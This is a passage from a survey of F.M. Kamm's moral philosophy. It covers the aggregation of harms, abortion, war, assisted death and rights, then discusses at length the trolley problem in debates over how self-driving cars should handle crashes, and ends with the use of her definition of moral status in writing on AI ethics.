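Singer also proposes comparing treatments by asking what trade-offs people would make within their own lives. If everyone would be indifferent between living ten years with quadriplegia and five years without it, he thinks curing two people of quadriplegia is as good as saving a third person's life, if each of the three would then live ten more years.

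Kamm objects that someone who gives up years of his own life gets the benefit himself, whereas here one person dies for the benefit of others. The method also has strange results. Suppose a permanently damaged ankle makes a life 95 per cent as good as it would otherwise be. A repair that lasts ten years is then worth half a year of healthy life, so by this method we should repair twenty-one ankles rather than give one person ten more years to live.

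An alternative is to compare people one pair at a time. Nobody with a headache stands to lose nearly as much as someone dying of appendicitis, so if the worst off have priority, no number of headaches outweighs the life. But pairwise comparison can favour treating people who already have AIDS over preventing future cases, even if prevention would save more lives. Those who are ill will certainly die without treatment, while each person prevention would protect has only a small risk of dying. Kamm says that on one view fairness requires this, but she does not settle whether that view is correct.

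In *Why sore throats don't aggregate against a life, but arms do*, Voorhoeve argues that Kamm is too restrictive about adding up harms to different people. One reason she gives for ignoring sore throats is that each of us has a duty to put up with one to save a life. We have no such duty to give up an arm, so Voorhoeve argues that enough lost arms should be able to outweigh a death. Kamm sometimes comes close to agreeing, at least when the choice is about which medical research to fund. But in *Intricate Ethics*, she argues that curing 10,000 people of paraplegia cannot outweigh saving one life. Voorhoeve finds it absurd to suggest that Britain's National Health Service should save the one person rather than cure the 10,000.

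Kamm replies that she considered and rejected his principle in 1993. She argues that nobody has a duty to lose several fingers to save a stranger, but an impartial distributor should not weigh that loss as the person who would suffer it does. Her paper on cost-effectiveness draws a similar contrast. I may use my own medicine to save my leg, even if it could save both of yours, but if the medicine is public property, the distributor should save your two legs. This is a good reply to Voorhoeve's principle, but it does not show why 10,000 cases of paraplegia cannot outweigh one death, and his objection still seems strong on that question.

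### Abortion, war and the end of life

Kamm originally meant to include *Creation and Abortion* (1992) in *Morality, Mortality*, but published it separately because of its length, according to a 1997 review of *Morality, Mortality* in the *Review of Metaphysics*. Her central claim in *Creation and Abortion* is that abortion can be permissible even if the fetus is a person from conception. She argues that an aborted fetus loses only life that it could not have had without using the woman's body, and that it has no right to use her body.

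She continues the argument in *Health Policy and Innocent Threats* (2025), where she considers laws that allow abortion only in early pregnancy. If the fetus is a person from conception, an early abortion gives it a shorter life than a late one would, so the limit is a puzzling way to respect it. The limit makes more sense if the fetus becomes a person gradually, because a woman who waits could then be killing a person when she might have had the abortion before it was one.

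Kamm doubts that a woman loses her right to an abortion by waiting. She imagines a pregnancy that continues only if the woman takes a harmless pill every week. If the woman may stop taking the pill after the fetus has become a person, presumably that is because the fetus still has no right to her body. That would also be a reason to allow a late abortion.

In *Ethics for Enemies* (2011), Kamm argues that the intentions of people who torture, commit terrorism or start a war do not generally affect whether their acts are permissible. A leader who starts a war for a bad reason may therefore still act permissibly if there is a good enough reason for the war. In *The Moral Target* (2012), she extends her nonconsequentialism to conduct during and after war, collaboration with wrongdoers, and nuclear deterrence. She argues that just war theory relies too heavily on the distinction between intending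 civilian deaths and merely foreseeing them, and that it also matters who would be harmed and how.

*Bioethical Prescriptions* (2013) collects essays on creating, ending, choosing between and improving lives. Kamm generally holds that medicine should not simply maximize good outcomes, but that traditional prohibitions need justification too. In "A Right to Choose Death?" (1997), for example, she challenges the prohibition on intending a patient's death. With a patient's consent, a doctor may give him morphine to relieve his pain even though it will kill him, if death is a lesser evil for him than the pain. Doctors may also intend a lesser evil for the sake of a patient's greater good. So if the patient wants to die and death is the lesser evil, a doctor may sometimes intend his death in order to end his pain. Anyone who accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion has to explain why death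 is different from other evils.

In *Almost Over* (2020), Kamm asks when someone might reasonably stop resisting death, or bring it about. She defends assisted suicide against several objections, but warns that the questionnaires and conversation guides used to plan end-of-life care can steer people towards giving up treatment. In *Review, F.M. Kamm, Almost Over*, Cholbi (2022) describes mortality as one of the central concerns of Kamm's career. She has continued to work on the subject, and in 2025 she listed an article on dignity and old age for publication that year and two on suicide as forthcoming.

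*Rights and Their Limits* (2022) examines what rights people have and when others may override them, in cases ranging from trolleys and self-driving cars to pandemics. Kamm holds that rights are not absolute, but that a better total outcome is not enough to justify infringing them. In her 2025 article, she develops the pandemic case. Someone who unknowingly carries a virus has done nothing wrong, but he may still have a duty to wear a mask that protects only other people. If he refuses, the authorities may make him wear one, even if it would be wrong to impose the same burden on him just to help people he does not endanger.

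## From an imagined ambulance to self-driving cars

In the second volume of *Morality, Mortality* (1996), Kamm imagined an ambulance that drives itself. Somebody has to program it in advance, either always to get dying patients to hospital as fast as possible, even if it will hit pedestrians on the way, or never to do so. Kamm asked whether anyone could ever justify the first setting. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, finds it striking that she had thought of such an example by then. Similar questions about real cars began appearing in newspapers almost two decades later.

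The ambulance differs from a runaway trolley because somebody chooses how it will behave before anyone knows who will be a patient and who will be a pedestrian. Suppose that over ten years the first setting would save fifty patients in a town and kill ten pedestrians. If all the residents are equally likely to be among the patients, and equally likely to be among the pedestrians, each has a better chance of surviving with that setting than without it. A consequentialist would presumably choose it, and purely self-interested residents might vote for it too.

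The Principle of Permissible Harm, which Kamm defends in the same book, seems to count against it. The pedestrians would die because of the drive to the hospital, and the drive is only a means of saving the patients. Her idea of inviolability also seems to count against it, since every resident would become someone whom an ambulance may run over to save others. But the residents would also become easier to save, which again raises Shelly Kagan's question of why inviolability should matter more than "saveability". Kamm replies that we should measure saveability one individual at a time, but this does not obviously help here, because each individual's prospects improve.

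### The Moral Machine

In 2015 the researchers Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan wrote that crashes in which a self-driving car cannot avoid harming someone closely resemble trolley cases. With several colleagues, they later created the Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors cartoon-like pictures of a self-driving car with two possible paths. Different people die on each path, for example three grandfathers on one and four toddlers on the other, and the visitor says what the car should do. Millions of people around the world took part.

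Nyholm reports that the answers varied between countries. People disagreed about whether a car should spare the young rather than the old, and about whether someone who breaks a traffic law should face a greater risk of being killed. The team also found that people want other people's cars to minimize total harm but their own to protect them. In 2016 a Mercedes representative said that the company's self-driving cars would always put their occupants first. Buyers seemed to want this, but the statement caused an outcry, and he took it back.

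The team argued that this research might be morally required. If self-driving cars eventually become much safer than ordinary ones, it matters that people are willing to use them, and they may refuse if they dislike how the cars handle crashes. This is a good reason to find out what the public will accept, but it doesn't show that the public is right. Kamm had made the same point to Marc Hauser about trolley cases. The philosopher John Harris objected more strongly to the survey. He thinks society should settle matters of life and death through slow legal and moral deliberation, not by collecting gut reactions to cartoons.

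### "The Use and Abuse of the Trolley Problem"

Kamm presented her own response under this title three times in 2019: to a discussion group of philosophers and lawyers in January, at Harvard's Safra Center in March and at the University of Granada in June. It became a chapter of *Ethics of artificial intelligence*, which Oxford University Press published in September 2020. The chapter's subtitle refers to self-driving cars, medical treatments and how harm is distributed. The collection grew partly out of a conference at NYU in October 2016. Its editor, S. Matthew Liao, had earlier criticized her explanation of the Loop Case. The chapter after hers is by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan.

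According to Nyholm, Kamm argues that many of the car cases people compare with the trolley problem do not raise it. Philosophers designed the trolley cases carefully to bring out particular moral distinctions. In these cases, the people in danger are all equally innocent, and the question is what a bystander should consider if he can save some of them only by killing others. Many of the Moral Machine's cases raise different questions.

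In the choice between grandfathers and toddlers, the car would kill people in the same way on either path, by running into them, and only their number and age differ. In both the Side-track and Bridge Cases, by contrast, one person is killed and five are saved, but the way he is killed differs. Someone could therefore answer every question about grandfathers and toddlers without indicating why we may turn a trolley but not push a man in front of it.

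In *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Lawlor (2022) makes the related point that the trolley problem is about explaining seemingly conflicting judgements about two cases, not deciding what to do in any single case. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) also attributes the misuse of trolley cases in discussions of autonomous vehicles to a misunderstanding of what philosophical thought experiments are for.

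Kamm accepts that the trolley problem can arise without a trolley. In her Tanner Lectures, she says it could arise for a flood or an unmanned missile that somebody could redirect from a large city towards a small country town. It could arise for cars too. Suppose a driverless car with failed brakes is heading for five people. In one version, it can turn onto a side road, where it will kill one pedestrian. In another, the only way to stop it is for a second car to push a pedestrian into its path. Anyone who would program cars to make the turn but not the push has to explain the difference, and Kamm's principles are an attempt to do so.

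Some writers apply the name "trolley problem" to a wider range of problems than Kamm or Thomson does. Lillehammer mentions one of them, Barbara Fried, who has complained about the problem's "intellectual hegemony" in moral philosophy. On Fried's usage, one might reasonably say that the Moral Machine is about the trolley problem, but it still does not test the distinctions Kamm cares about.

### Liability to harm

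Kamm's other main point, as Nyholm describes it, is that people in a real crash may not be equally innocent. Some may be more liable to harm, meaning they have a weaker claim not to be harmed, for example because they created the danger. Suppose a cyclist rides through a red light, and a car can avoid him only by mounting the pavement and hitting someone waiting to cross. One person will be hit either way, but it seems fairer that it should be the cyclist, and a principle designed for equally innocent people cannot explain why.

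The philosopher Antti Kauppinen made virtually the same point in "Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?", also published in 2020, and extended it to the people who use the cars. If an ordinary car is heading for an innocent bystander and a neutral third party can redirect it, Kauppinen thinks the third party must do so, even if this kills the driver, because the driver is responsible for the risk. He argues that users of driverless cars are responsible for risk in a similar way, so the cars should be programmed to shift risk from innocent outsiders to their users.

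In *The New Trolley Problem*, Fiona Woollard agrees that responsibility for risk matters but thinks the situation may be more complicated. In Kauppinen's example, it seems to her to matter that the driver would count as killing the bystander if the car hit him. Responsibility may also matter indirectly. When a driverless car does harm, perhaps we count its user as doing harm partly because we hold the user responsible for the risk.

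Her reply exposes a gap in Kauppinen's argument. A driver chooses to bring a dangerous machine onto the road and then steers it, whereas someone in a driverless car only chooses to travel in it. In that respect the user is more like a taxi passenger, and few people think taxi passengers lose some of their claim to protection when their driver makes a mistake. Kauppinen could answer that there would be no journey, and so no risk, without passengers. But this is also true of taxis, so he would need to explain why calling a driverless car makes someone more responsible than hailing a cab.

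### A dying passenger and a trapped pedestrian

In *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?*, Woollard also develops a case similar to Kamm's ambulance case. A self-driving car is taking an injured passenger to hospital, and an innocent pedestrian is trapped ahead, where the road is too narrow for the car to swerve. If the car stops, the passenger will die, and if it carries on, it will kill the pedestrian. Woollard calls this a version of a case that Kamm has discussed, and judges that the car should stop.

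One person dies whichever setting the programmer chooses, so counting deaths does not help. Woollard argues that carrying on would do harm to the pedestrian, while stopping would only allow harm to the passenger. She supports the distinction with two cases in which Bob has been bitten by a snake and will die unless he reaches hospital quickly. In one, a boulder blocks the road, and Bob can clear it only by pushing it down a slope onto Victor, who is trapped there. In the other, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor, and Bob could stop it with his car but would then reach hospital too late. Most people would say that Bob may not push the boulder but may drive on, even though in both cases Victor can survive only if Bob dies.

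Woollard thinks we need this distinction if our bodies are really to belong to us. They would not be ours if other people were free to interfere with them, or if we had to put them at other people's disposal, whenever that would do more good. If Bob pushes the boulder, he interferes with Victor's body. If morality required Bob to stop the rolling boulder, he would have to use his own car and give up his life for Victor's benefit.

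All this is about human agents, and a car may not be able to do harm in the same sense. Lightning does not violate the rights of the person it strikes. The philosophers Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves argue that autonomous machines are closer to natural disasters than to people, because they have no beliefs or desires and so cannot act for reasons. Christian List disagrees. He thinks driverless cars can have beliefs and desires in the way that companies can, and that engineers could even design them to make moral judgements.

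Woollard argues that the pedestrian can have protection whoever is right about this. We already treat an ordinary car as an extension of its driver's body, so a driver who freezes at the wheel and hits someone counts as doing harm even though he did not move. We have not yet settled on a comparable understanding of driverless cars. We might treat what the car does as the act of some person connected with it, or agree to treat the car as an agent in its own right. Woollard thinks there may be no single correct answer until we adopt a convention. But she rejects having no constraint at all, because nobody should be happy with a car that will simply run over pedestrians.

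Kamm's approach may have an advantage here. As Woollard notes, we can read Kamm's account as centred on the victim, because inviolability is so important to it. The pedestrian in front of the car is the same kind of being as the man on the bridge, whether or not a person is driving. This does not settle the matter, since inviolability concerns what others may do to a person and does not apply to lightning. But a car has programmers, and we can ask whether they may choose a setting on which it will run the pedestrian over, which was also the question about the ambulance.

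Liability also matters in this case. If the pedestrian is trapped through no fault of his own, he has no special liability, and if Kauppinen is right about users, the passenger has some. Both considerations favour stopping. If the pedestrian had instead been lying in the road for a dare, his claim not to be harmed would be weaker, but it might not be weak enough to permit the car to run him over. Anyone programming the car would need to know how much weight to give liability.

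### Should we trust judgements about crashes?

Königs (2022) poses the most direct challenge to Kamm's way of working in *Of trolleys and self-driving cars*. He regards the trolley problem as a paradox, because we judge that killing one person to save several is permissible in some cases and not in others, yet the cases do not appear to differ in any way that matters. An "optimistic" solution would identify a principle that explains our judgements and show that it is independently plausible. Königs accepts that such a principle would probably apply to self-driving cars too, despite the risk and many other complications in real crashes, but he doubts that anyone will find one.

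Königs's main evidence is that philosophers have tried for decades without agreeing on a principle, and that some of our judgements look arbitrary. The psychologist Joshua Greene found that most people think it is wrong to push the man off the bridge, but a majority think it is permissible to drop him onto the track by using a switch to open a trapdoor. It is very hard to see why the method should make a moral difference. Königs concludes that our judgements about trolley cases, and about very similar cases with cars, are probably responses to irrelevant features. He argues that people who work on the ethics of self-driving cars should therefore discount these judgements and rely on more general ones. He explicitly rejects Kamm's "method of cases" for this purpose, and he doubts that we can learn anything from the Moral Machine's results about how cars should behave.

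Kamm can answer part of this. She thinks a driver may not press a button that topples a man in front of the trolley, so she presumably does not share the majority's judgement about the trapdoor. If so, her principles do not need to fit it. Königs also acknowledges that she requires a principle to express something morally important, not merely to match the cases. But if her principles fit only her own judgements, other people have less reason to program cars by them.

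Königs's alternative also has difficulties. One of his general judgements is that people travelling by car must not shift risks onto pedestrians and cyclists. This gives a plausible answer about the trapped pedestrian without relying on a judgement about that case. But suppose the car is carrying five dying passengers. Königs also holds that killing fewer people is easier to justify than killing more, but this does not settle whether to kill one person or let five die. He admits that ethicists disagree about whether the difference between doing and allowing harm matters. It is hard to see how they could resolve this without considering cases like Bob's boulder or the ambulance.

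### Is the comparison useful?

Nyholm was himself an early sceptic. In 2016 he and Jilles Smids argued that trolley cases leave out uncertainty and legal responsibility, which are both central to real crashes. In a trolley case, we know exactly who will die if the trolley turns, whereas a programmer has to deal with probabilities, such as a small chance of killing a cyclist by swerving and a larger chance of injuring a passenger by braking. Teachers usually tell students to ignore legal responsibility in trolley cases, but nobody could ignore it when an experimental Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

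Other critics doubt that cars will face such dilemmas at all. Rebecca Davnall argues that the safest choice for a car in working order will always be to brake hard rather than swerve. Geoff Keeling replies that the cases are meant to clarify what matters to us, so they don't need to be realistic, just as the ideal gas law doesn't need to describe every actual gas. This seems right, and Kamm uses her cases the same way. But a programmer would still have to handle the probabilities, and Keeling's reply doesn't help with that.

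By 2023, Nyholm had come to think that comparing self-driving cars with the trolley problem was almost bound to be useful. Either the trolley problem raises issues that matter for cars, or explaining why it does not helps us see what does matter. He recommends using it alongside other methods, such as legal reasoning, without relying on it too much. The second half of his argument sets a standard that is easy to meet, since we can learn something by contrasting cars with almost anything. Still, Kamm's chapter is a good example, because she draws attention to liability by pointing out that the trolley cases leave it out.

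Nyholm discusses that chapter directly. Königs mainly discusses Kamm's general method, although a note in *Of trolleys and self-driving cars* lists the chapter among discussions of whether the trolley problem is relevant to autonomous vehicles. Woollard discusses Kamm's imagined ambulance and her work on killing and letting die, but replies to Kauppinen on responsibility for risk. The questions have become more practical since they wrote, as companies such as Waymo now carry passengers in driverless cars in several American cities.

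### Kamm's writing on AI and her definition of moral status

Self-driving cars are a small part of Kamm's work. In March 2025, she listed more than a hundred articles, chapters and reviews besides her books. The 2020 chapter is the only publication whose title mentions self-driving cars or artificial intelligence, though she also discusses the cars in *Rights and Their Limits* (2022). Most of her recent and forthcoming papers are about death, suicide, abortion and pandemics. None of the titles, including those of her work in progress, refers to the dangers of advanced AI.

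Writers on AI have also drawn on Kamm's definition of moral status. In *Intricate Ethics*, she says that a being has moral status when it counts morally in its own right, so that there are things we may or may not do to it for its own sake. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the best-known writers on the risks of advanced AI, adopt this definition in "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence" (2014). They explain that a rock has no moral status because we may crush it without any concern for the rock itself. They then ask what would give an AI system moral status, and consider the capacity for experiences such as pain and the higher mental abilities that we associate with persons.

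The definition covers what it means to have moral status but not which beings have it, so Bostrom and Yudkowsky can use it without attributing any view about machines to Kamm. Judging by their titles, her own papers on moral status deal with clones, embryos and future people.
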